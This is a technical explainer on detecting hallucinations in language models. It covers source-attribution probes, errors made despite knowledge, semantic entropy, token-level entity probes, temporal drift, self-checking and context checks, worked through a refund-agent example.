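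Tracing a false claim to its source requires testing for the claim itself instead of the correct answer. If an agent wrongly gives a return period of 90 days, and the model also says "90 days" when asked about return periods in general, the weights are a plausible source of the mistake.

A context search and a closed-book test together settle many cases:

| Claim by the refund agent | In the context? | Produced without documents? | Likely source |
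|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle cost $48.00 | Yes | No | Context |
| UPS tracking numbers usually start with 1Z | No | Yes | Weights |
| Returns are possible for 30 days | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| The customer has until 2 November | No | No | Inference or invention |

The undecided row is where a source probe would be most useful.

### AttriWiki: training a probe to recognize the source

Brink and colleagues trained their source probes on a dataset called AttriWiki. The main difficulty was obtaining examples with reliable labels, because people can't see which source a model used. They solved it by making only one source available at a time:

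1. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages, and GPT-4o-mini chose up to three named entities from each passage, leaving out numbers and dates.
2. They ran the closed-book test on each entity with the model under study.
3. If the model knew the entity, GPT-4o-mini removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall the name.
4. If the model didn't know the entity, its name stayed in the passage, so the model had to read it. GPT-4o-mini removed a different entity, because otherwise the probe could have learned to recognize edited passages.
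5. GPT-4o-mini added an unfinished sentence such as "The [description] is called ...", and the model completed it.

Brink and colleagues recorded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B at the first token of the completion and at the last token of the name. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model.

The simplest probe reads only the final layer. A better one learns how much weight to give each layer. If *h*ₗ is the hidden state at layer *l*, and the weights αₗ are positive and sum to 1, the probe computes

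*h̄* = Σ αₗ*h*ₗ

*p* = σ(*w* · *h̄* + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are learned, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and *p* is the estimated probability that the answer came from the weights. A third version replaces the last line with a small neural network.

The small network scored highest, with a Macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.95 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. The weighted linear probe scored 0.94 to 0.96 there and about 0.92 at the first token. The final-layer probe scored 0.84 to 0.90. Some of this success may come from the wording of the passages, since classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68.

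Without retraining, the weighted linear probe was 92% to nearly 100% accurate on SQuAD, where the answers are in the supplied passages, and on WebQuestions, which has no passages. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a detector that only checked whether a passage was present would get both datasets right.

Brink and colleagues paired SQuAD questions that the models could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe attributed 92% of the answers to the weights, so it wasn't simply reacting to the presence of a passage. It was less reliable when the irrelevant passage contained the answer's exact words. The linear probe scored 0.724, and the small network fell to 0.541, close to chance. The linear probe is therefore the safer choice, although it scored slightly lower on AttriWiki.

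When both the passage and the model's weights could supply the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Nobody can check this figure, which is in the undecided row of the table, because the labelling method works only when one source is unavailable.

#### Source and correctness

Models make more errors when they use the wrong source. In one test, the models could answer correctly from their weights, but their context contained an irrelevant passage. When the probe indicated that a model had used the passage anyway, the risk of a wrong answer was up to about 70% higher. This is a relative increase, so an error rate of 20% would become 34%. In the opposite test, the answer was in the passage but not in the weights, and the risk was about 30% higher when a model relied on its weights.

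But an answer can be wrong even when its source is labeled correctly. The agent that misread the shipping charge as $9.60 was using the right source, and a perfect source probe would have detected that. Brink and colleagues likewise found that many errors remained when the models had used the appropriate source.

The probe also requires a new classifier for each model, and its training data excludes numbers and dates, which account for most of a refund agent's errors.

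### Errors of ignorance and errors despite knowledge

A model can produce a false claim from its weights whether or not they also encode the correct fact. If they do, the model may be able to correct the error without an outside source.

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called WACK (wrong answer despite having correct knowledge) for collecting examples of both kinds of error. It applies the six-answer test and labels an error as ignorance if the model never gives the correct answer. For facts the model gets right all six times, WACK tries to induce an error.

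One way to make a model wrongly answer a question it knows is to put three false answers before the question, for example that Jane Austen wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Asked what Americans celebrate on the first Monday in September, Gemma-2-9B answered "Labor Day" after correct examples but "Independence Day" after false ones. Another prompt casts the model as Bob, a weak student who only needs to pass a test, and includes deliberate typing errors. Most answers stayed correct even after the false examples. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered 1,675 of the 15,829 TriviaQA questions it knew, or about 11%.

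Simhi and colleagues then trained probes to sort answers into correct answers, errors of ignorance and errors despite knowledge. With the false examples, the probes were 60% to 70% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. The hidden states therefore contain some information about the type of error. But questions that a model can't answer may also be about more obscure subjects, and a probe could detect that obscurity.

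WACK's prompts are somewhat artificial, because few users begin by listing false statements. *HACK* (2025) added more ordinary prompts, including instructions to be accurate. Given one such instruction, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear, which is correct, to the Arctic fox. Across three models and all types of prompt, the models gave wrong answers for 4% to 6% of the facts they knew on TriviaQA, and 7% to 14% on Natural Questions. The instructions may not be the only cause, because the test of what the models knew included three worked examples and these prompts included only one.

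*HACK* checked its labels with steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it answers. If *F* is the average state for correct answers and *H* the average for hallucinated ones, steering replaces a state *E* with

*E*′ = *E* + α(*F* − *H*)

where α sets the strength. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the weights already hold the answer. It corrected between 13% and 21% of errors despite knowledge, compared with 5% to 7% of errors of ignorance. This supports the distinction between the two groups, but steering is a poor test for a single answer, because it failed on most errors of both types.

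Probes trained under one type of prompt also detected errors that a model made despite knowing the answer under the other types, with a drop of less than five percentage points. But different models made these errors on largely different questions, so a test set built for one model is a poor guide to another's mistakes.

Models sometimes give a wrong answer even though they know the right one, and some of these errors are hard to spot because the model is confident. *HACK* classed between 9% and 43% of errors made despite knowledge as highly certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Methods that abstain when the model is uncertain did well on hallucinations overall but much worse on these highly certain errors.

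### Knowing the parts but getting the question wrong

Models can also make errors despite knowing the relevant facts when nobody is trying to mislead them. Hu, Tong and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026) with ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out. For example, one question asks whether a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The model sees only the two names and the description, so it has to recall the relevant facts.

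Hu and colleagues also asked a separate component question about how the decisive fact applied to each of the two scientists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking effort chose the wrong scientist in 23.90% of the full questions. It had answered both component questions correctly in 60.66% of those errors, and both incorrectly in only 1.29%.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking effort | Share of all questions | Error rate on the full question |
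|---|---|---|
| Both component questions right | 76.34% | 18.99% |
| At least one wrong | 23.66% | 39.74% |

Knowing the facts halved the error rate, but many errors remained. In six of the eight combinations of model and thinking effort, more than half of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both component questions correctly. The exceptions were Claude and DeepSeek at high effort, which also made far fewer errors overall than they did at low effort. If the component questions had yes-or-no answers, some correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, so the share of errors made despite knowing the facts may be somewhat lower.

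Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations from training that override the decisive fact. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors. The evidence for their explanation is indirect, since outsiders can't inspect the models' training data.

Putting both scientists' profiles in the context nearly eliminated the errors, reducing Claude's from 699 to 5. So a lookup can help even when the model already knows the facts. But learned associations can still override information in the context. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates on these questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

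### Four regimes of error

*When the Wrong Key Wins*, from September 2026, extends the distinction between ignorance and errors despite knowledge to four "regimes". For ScientistQA and TriviaQA, it assigns each error using the closed-book score *p*, which is high when the model favours the correct answer, and six new answers to the original prompt:

| Regime | Closed-book score | Wrong answers out of six | Detector expected to work best |
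|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Below 0.25 | Any number | Comparison with outside evidence |
| Knowledge deficit | 0.25 to 0.75 | Any number | Uncertainty or hidden states |
| Context distraction | Above 0.75 | 5 or 6 | Removing keywords |
| Unstable inference | Above 0.75 | 2 to 4 | Uncertainty or hidden states |

If the model knows the answer and gets at most one of the six wrong, the error stays unclassified.

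A closed-book test makes no sense for DROP, a dataset whose questions are about a given passage and often require arithmetic. *When the Wrong Key Wins* instead uses a minimal-evidence test, which keeps only the question and the one or two passage sentences that share the most words with it, after checking that they are enough to work out the answer. If the model answers correctly at least five times out of six with this short version but keeps failing with the full passage, the rest of the passage is probably distracting it. For the maths word problems in GSM8K, the test keeps only the chain of calculations, and four correct answers out of six are enough.

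When a model fails one of these tests, the error counts as wrong knowledge if the model gives the same wrong answer at least five times, and as a knowledge deficit otherwise. These names are misleading for the DROP test, which supplies the facts, so failing it suggests poor reading or arithmetic more than a missing fact in the weights.

The table shows the share of errors in each regime. The second row covers only ScientistQA questions for which an earlier test showed that the model had learned the relevant facts.

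| Dataset | Errors | Wrong knowledge | Knowledge deficit | Context distraction | Unstable inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA | 1,334 | 5.4% | 43.0% | 34.7% | 15.3% |
| ScientistQA, facts known | 453 | 0.0% | 14.6% | 57.0% | 26.1% |
| TriviaQA | 500 | 47.6% | 37.4% | 11.2% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K | 471 | 7.2% | 21.0% | 47.1% | 20.0% |
| DROP | 500 | 8.6% | 24.0% | 57.0% | 9.8% |

These shares can't be compared across datasets because the tests differ, but the two ScientistQA rows can be compared with each other. As expected, restricting the questions to known facts lowers the share of knowledge deficits and raises the share of distraction. ScientistQA has no documents, so the distracting "context" is the description in the question.

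The keyword-removal detector applies the passage-removal test to individual words or phrases. It finds the one that most affects the model's choice between two answers, removes it, and measures how the preference changes. In one example, the model must decide whether a musician on the Warner Bros. label who never played with the All-Stars is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. If a strong association with "Warner Bros." made the model choose Clapton, removing that phrase should make it switch to Stewart, the correct answer. If the model had chosen Stewart because of "All-Stars", removing that name would only make it less certain.

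The results for Llama-3.1-8B partly support the recommended pairings. On ScientistQA questions with known facts, where distraction is most common, keyword removal had an AUC of 0.910. The best detector based on hidden states scored 0.730, and the best one based on uncertainty scored 0.593. Comparison with outside evidence did slightly better than keyword removal, at 0.926, but that detector had access to the scientists' full profiles.

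The pairings fit the other datasets less well. In GSM8K, distraction is also the largest regime, yet hidden states (0.806) and uncertainty (0.790) beat keyword removal (0.747). *When the Wrong Key Wins* suggests that distraction in a long calculation doesn't depend on a single word. On TriviaQA, keyword removal (0.949) beat outside evidence (0.823), although wrong knowledge is the largest regime and the pairings therefore favor outside evidence. Each score covers a whole dataset with mixed causes of error, so it can't show how well a detector works within one regime.

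Combining keyword removal with uncertainty helped on GSM8K, reaching 0.821, but a similar combination brought no gain on ScientistQA. A running agent can't use the regimes to choose a detector, because assigning an error to a regime requires knowing the correct answer.

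## Detecting errors in what the model recalls from its weights

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent when UPS started, and the agent answers "1919" from memory. The company began in 1907 and took the name United Parcel Service in 1919. The context mentions neither date, so a context checker has nothing to compare the answer with. Without outside evidence, a detector has to rely on how much the model's answers vary, what its hidden states look like while it writes, or what it replies when asked to check the answer.

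### Entropy over tokens and over meanings

Token entropy is calculated for each token, but a name or date often spans several tokens, so the detector needs a rule for combining the values. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest entropy of any token in the name or date. It does the same with perplexity, which depends only on the probability *p* of the token that the model chose and equals 1/*p*.

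Both measures also react to wording. A model that is sure of 1907 may still hesitate between "UPS started in" and "The company dates from". Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. Obeso and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. The model answers the same question *k* = 10 times, with some randomness.
2. GPT-4.1 compares the answers in pairs and links two answers if each implies the other.
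3. Linked answers form a group *c*, whose probability is its share of the answers: *p*(*c*) = |*c*| / *k*.
4. The semantic entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*).

Here is an invented example with ten answers to the question about UPS:

| Meaning | Answers | *p*(*c*) | −*p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 1919 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1913 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

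If all ten answers had different wording and the detector compared only the wording, the entropy would be log 10, or about 2.30. The result depends on how strictly GPT-4.1 judges whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer of "1907, in Seattle" implies "1907", but not the other way round, so a strict judge would put the two in separate groups.

Repeated answers have to be compared as well as generated, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs. The paper's estimator, based on Bayesian statistics, matched earlier ones with 41% fewer answers on average. The computation multiplies in long texts, because Obeso and colleagues have to cut the text off before each name or date and generate ten continuations from there.

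### Errors that come out the same every time

Both entropies miss errors that a model makes confidently and consistently. If it gives the wrong answer "1919" all ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, so the detector rates this answer as more reliable than the mostly correct set in the table.

Models fairly often repeat the same wrong answer every time they are asked. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer SQuAD questions ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, but this requires changing the model and can help only if the model is uncertain in the first place.

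*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a detector for confabulations, a subset of hallucinations. *When the Wrong Key Wins* contrasts confabulations with systematic errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer with high likelihood. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" differently, for errors that recur however the question is phrased, and calls errors that an equivalent phrasing corrects "semantic illusions".

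Rephrasing the question can therefore expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. If the agent answers "1919" when asked when UPS started but "1907" when asked how old the company is, the disagreement signals a possible error. Since 1907 is correct, it also shows that the model can produce the right answer without a lookup. Rephrasing doesn't expose an error that the model repeats under every wording.

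### A probe for invented names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues wanted a detector that could flag errors in a long answer while the model was still writing it, which rules out repeated sampling. They trained probes to score each token as it appears and flag invented entities, such as people, places, dates, quantities and citations. They chose entities because each has a definite position in the text. Fact-checking systems usually rewrite claims as separate sentences, which loses the link to the original tokens.

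#### Labelling by web search

Five open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families wrote long answers to questions about research topics, famous people and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail counts as an error if Claude couldn't confirm it. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the training data. Another 3,000 training examples were short answers to TriviaQA questions.

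The researchers checked the labels in two main ways. First, a person independently searched the web and agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities, though the sample was so small that the true rate could be from about 71% to 92%. Second, the researchers planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. These errors may have been easier to find than natural ones, because Wikipedia's facts are easy to look up.

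The labels for the long test answers come from the same process, so the results partly measure how well the probes predict Claude's judgement. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers, the AUC rose by about 0.01, so the choice of labelling model had little effect.

#### The probe and its loss

The probe has much the same form as the linear source probe of Brink and colleagues, but scores each token *i* from its hidden state *h*ᵢ:

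*p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. The probe uses a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest *p*ᵢ among its tokens.

Training is harder than the equation suggests, because an entity's label applies to all its tokens. Suppose the model writes "born in 2002" and only the final "02" is wrong. If the probe gives the four tokens 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, it has found the error, but an ordinary loss penalizes the three low scores. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine a loss over tokens with a loss over the highest score in each span:

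*L*(probe) = (1 − ω) Σ *w*ᵢ BCE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + ω Σ BCE(*y*ₛ, max *p*ᵢ)

The first sum runs over tokens and the second over entity spans. The labels *y* are 1 for hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and the weight *w*ᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log *p* for a label of 1 and −log(1 − *p*) for a label of 0. In the example, the unweighted token losses add up to about 6.3, while the span-max loss is only 0.1. For a correct entity, the span-max loss is low only if every token scores low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from all tokens at first and then increasingly from the most informative one.

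A stronger version, like RAGognizer, also trains small sets of extra weights in the model, called LoRA adapters. These improve detection but can change what the model writes, so the total loss includes a penalty:

*L* = (1 − λ) *L*(probe) + λ *L*(reg)

The penalty can be the ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's predictions π move from the original's, π₀:

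KL = Σ π log(π / π₀)

The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 chose the adapted model's answers over the original's, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Version | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
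| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty, which preserves the model's quality with almost no loss in detection performance. But most of their LoRA results come from the version with the small next-token penalty, which made the model's answers noticeably worse.

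#### Results against uncertainty measures

Each cell gives the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B, followed by the recall at a 10% false positive rate. LongFact has long factual answers, HealthBench has medical ones, and MATH has mathematical problems. The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH.

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 / 30% | 0.64 / 24% | 0.81 / 50% | 0.78 / 43% |
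| Token entropy | 0.71 / 30% | 0.65 / 24% | 0.84 / 55% | 0.69 / 32% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 / 39% | 0.60 / 26% | 0.81 / 55% | 0.79 / 40% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 / 65% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.86 / 69% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 / 72% | 0.91 / 71% | 0.98 / 95% | 0.88 / 65% |

The probes clearly outperform the uncertainty measures on long answers. The gap is smaller on short answers, and for Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored higher than the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.938 versus 0.918). The TriviaQA scores are somewhat inflated for every method, because the test kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

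A recall of 72% at 10% false positives is still modest, since most flags would be false alarms where errors are rare.

#### Transfer to other answers, models and tasks

Short answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, but in tests on Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained on short answers did worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones. The gap was about 0.10 AUC, and more training data didn't close it. On short answers, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of those trained on short ones.

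Probes transferred well between models. A probe's AUC on text from another of the five models was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on text from its own model. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B performed about equally well whether it was trained on text from Mistral or from Llama-3.1-8B. Probes on larger models were better at classifying text from every model, and text from larger models was harder to classify. This suggests that a probe partly relies on the reading model's knowledge to check facts, since it has no access to another model's uncertainty during writing.

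The result on MATH is the most surprising, because a wrong calculation usually contains no invented name or citation. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest token score and reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 on the larger model. The probe must therefore detect more than fabricated entities, perhaps including how hard the problem is. Other detectors have done much worse on unfamiliar data, so these results may not be typical.

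#### Withholding doubtful answers

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model mid-answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the system replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe scored any token above 0.5. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

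For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and correct answers fell from 212 to 96. Obeso and colleagues consider losing more than half of the correct answers impractical for real use.

#### What the probe was not built to find

Many false statements contain only real entities. For example, "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real institution and year, but may be false of the person described. The labelling sometimes caught such errors by marking a whole phrase, though this blurs what counts as an entity.

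Obeso and colleagues also state that they did not explicitly target context-dependent hallucinations, where the output contradicts a source text. The refund agent's claim of a 90-day return period is an error of this kind. Their probe, listed as HallucinationProbes in the RAGognizer comparison, showed the same weakness there.

### Do hidden states show truth or only recall?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, so the probe's success may not mean that models have an internal sign of truth. A model may correctly answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama studied because training has linked the two names, and the same link may lead it to answer "Chicago" when asked where he was born. The paper calls the second answer an associated hallucination. If the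 model knows nothing about a person and produces a plausible city, the hallucination is unassociated.

To separate the two, they gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and compared the model's predictions before (*P*) and after (*Q*), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

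JS = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2

A large value means the answer depended heavily on the name. An error counted as an associated hallucination if its value was above the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, as AUC for Llama.

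| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Consistency of five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row shows that a detector can do well just by recognizing obscure subjects, as the WACK probes may have done. Page views contain no information about the answer, yet they detect unassociated errors about as well as the model's own probabilities.

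Associated errors are more common when the subject is famous. Cheang and colleagues grouped subjects by page views. In the least popular third, about 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 14% and 34%, so almost three in ten errors were of the kind that detectors tend to miss. Overall, unassociated errors were five times as common as associated ones, so a single combined score would mostly reflect performance on the easier kind.

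The same difference limits attempts to train models to refuse. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for associated errors to only 33%.

Some of the overlap, the similar attention patterns, is expected because Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for depending on the subject as much as correct answers do. But changing the hidden states directly, without changing attention, also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. The best probe still scored 0.69, so some information about truth, or something correlated with it, remained.

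These results don't refute Obeso and colleagues, who used far more training data and long answers. Their probe's success on MATH is also hard to explain by how obscure a subject is. But they don't separate associated errors from unassociated ones, so we can't tell how their probe would handle "1919", a real date from UPS's history.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined what probes depend on when they judge an answer. They blocked attention from all later tokens to the key words of a question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". If this changed the probe's verdict, they classed the case as question-anchored. Otherwise they classed it as answer-anchored, meaning the probe could reach its verdict from the answer alone.

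Across 12 models and four question sets, the cases split into two clear groups, question-anchored and answer-anchored. The definition of the groups partly guarantees a difference in how the probe reacts, so two further tests are better evidence. Replacing the question's subject changed the probe's prediction far more often in question-anchored cases. Removing the question and giving the model only its own answer also changed the probe's estimates for those cases, but left them nearly the same for answer-anchored cases.

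Question-anchored cases involved more popular subjects, and the models answered them more accurately. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that models use what they have learned about a subject when they have learned enough. For obscure subjects, the probe apparently has to rely on the answer itself.

Luo and colleagues used the distinction to build two better detectors. Mixture-of-Probes trains one probe for each type of case and a third that estimates the probability π that a case is question-anchored:

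*p* = π · *p*(question probe) + (1 − π) · *p*(answer probe)

Pathway Reweighting instead strengthens or weakens the attention from the answer to the question before the probe reads the hidden state. It does this only during detection, so the model's answers don't change. The table gives the AUC for Llama-3-8B as a percentage.

| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
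| Lowest token score | 85.4 | 70.9 | 61.3 | 56.5 |
| Ordinary probe | 88.7 | 77.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Two ordinary probes combined | 89.1 | 78.7 | 84.6 | 71.2 |
| Mixture-of-Probes | 92.1 | 81.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| Pathway Reweighting | 94.0 | 83.1 | 87.8 | 79.1 |

Pathway Reweighting gained 5 to 9 points over an ordinary probe, and 3 to 6 on Mistral-7B. Combining two ordinary probes helped much less, so the distinction seems useful. It is still unknown whether these gains extend to associated errors, which also depend on the question's subject and so may well look like correct question-anchored answers.

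### Facts that have gone out of date

Some recalled facts were true at training time but have since gone out of date, like Tokyo as the latest Olympic host. Llama-2, whose training data end in September 2022, names Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, but Josh Shapiro had taken office by then. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, call this temporal drift. If *a*(*t*) is the correct answer at time *t*, and τ is the date when the training data end, a fact has drifted if

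*a*(τ) ≠ *a*(now)

They collected 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners, with exact dates from Wikidata. They trained linear probes on six models to predict whether a fact had drifted. Questions about later years are more likely to concern drifted facts, so a probe could succeed using only the year in the question. To limit this shortcut, they tested only questions about years after each model's training data ended, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average.

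The drift probes still reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.95, while token entropy, semantic entropy and correctness probes averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. Removing the directions in the hidden states that the uncertainty and correctness probes used barely changed the drift probes' AUC. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that models represent drift separately from both uncertainty and correctness.

Their claim that no existing method can detect outdated answers goes too far, because predicting that a fact has changed is a different task from detecting a wrong answer. Mean token entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 when the model named a past office-holder, and 2.93 when it named someone who had never held the post. Entropy therefore gives some warning, but not enough. A threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55% of the outdated answers, and 31% of the outdated answers had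 lower entropy than the typical correct answer.

It's also unclear how a model could represent a change that happened after its training. Elbadry and colleagues gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two training cutoffs. The older model's probe gave the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases, so the score depends on more than the wording of the question. However, each model had its own probe, and the two probes' scores may not be on the same scale.

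One possible explanation comes from their steering experiment. Adding the drift direction to the hidden states lowered the score of the outdated name and mostly raised that of the current one, but the effect was similar when the original answer was correct. They interpret the direction as a sign of competition between possible office-holders, rather than of staleness specifically. The probe may therefore be estimating how changeable a fact is.

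Another probe distinguished outdated names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.99. This could help diagnose an error, but the natural remedy in both cases is to look up the correct name.

### Asking the model to check itself

Self-checking is the easiest method to try because it needs no access to hidden states. Obeso and colleagues asked models whether a given sentence in their previous answer contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and fine-tuning the models for the task helped only slightly. The larger Llama model did substantially better than the smaller one.

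Results also depend on the detection method. Luo and colleagues tested P(True), which scores an answer by the probability the model assigns to it being true. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, its AUC was between 0.45 and 0.58, close to chance even on short questions.

Letting the model reason first can considerably improve detection. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models paraphrase 26,803 true sentences and then make a false version of each by changing one detail, such as a musician's country. The same models then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation, either directly or after reasoning step by step.

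| Model | Recall, direct answer | Recall, step by step | Precision, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% | 89.2% |

Part of the gain comes from flagging more sentences overall. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the false positive rate implied by these figures rose from about 4% to 11%. But accuracy also rose, from 59.0% to 73.5%, so reasoning did more than increase the number of flags. All three models are old, and current ones may do better.

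The planted errors are a more serious limitation. A model that writes "Ireland" because someone asked for a false sentence may still encode in its weights that the musician is Scottish. If its weights encode the false claim instead, the model is likely to confirm it. Kadotani and colleagues tried to show that their errors resembled natural ones by hiding the changed detail and asking the model to fill it in. The model chose the planted error 3.17% of the time, above their chance estimate of 0.775% but still rare.

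GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more errors about popular subjects, with over 80% recall for geography and companies but under 40% for people and entertainment. Kadotani and colleagues conclude that self-checking works when the model has enough knowledge. Cheang and colleagues found that most associated errors were also about popular subjects, but they didn't test self-checking, so it's unclear whether step-by-step reasoning would correct those errors or repeat them.

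## Checking claims against the context

When an answer should rest on a document or a tool result, a detector can compare the two directly. This usually takes four steps:

1. Split the output into claims that can each be true or false.
2. Choose the evidence for each claim, such as a tool result or a paragraph of the policy, but not the agent's own earlier messages.
3. Test whether the evidence supports the claim.
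4. Mark the span, meaning the exact words that lack support.

The last step is useful because most of an answer may be right. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, point out that one wrong field or method name can change what a program does while the rest of the code is correct. They sort unsupported spans into three categories:

- A contradiction conflicts with the evidence.
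- A fabricated reference names something that doesn't exist in the evidence, such as a method, a section or an identifier.
- An unsupported addition is a claim or behaviour that the evidence never mentions and nobody asked for.

Suppose the refund agent writes: "The kettle cost $48.00 and shipping was $9.60. Under section 7 of our policy, you can return it until 2 November, and we'll collect it free of charge." This message contains one error of each kind. The shipping charge contradicts the context. Section 7 is a fabricated reference, because the policy has only four sections. Free collection is an unsupported addition, because the policy doesn't mention collection.

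### Exact checks without a model

The simplest check is an ordinary program that searches the text of the documents and tool results for every number, date and identifier in the answer.

| Words in the answer | Correct? | Exact check |
|---|---|---|
| "$48.00" | Yes | Passes it |
| "$9.60" | No, the record has $6.90 | Flags it |
| "section 7" | No, the policy has four sections | Flags it |
| "2 November" | Yes, it follows from the delivery date and the policy | Raises a false alarm |
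| "collect it free of charge" | No, the policy doesn't mention it | Misses it |

The check takes almost no compute and always returns the same result for the same input. But it can't verify an inference, and it misses any error that contains no number or name. It also misses errors where the agent attaches a value from the context to the wrong field. If the agent wrote that shipping cost $48.00, the check would pass the claim because $48.00 appears in the order record, even if it is the value of another field. Comparing the number with the shipping field alone would catch this error, but the program would first have to work out which field the sentence is about. A difference in format, such as "3 October" and "2026-10-03", can also cause a false alarm.

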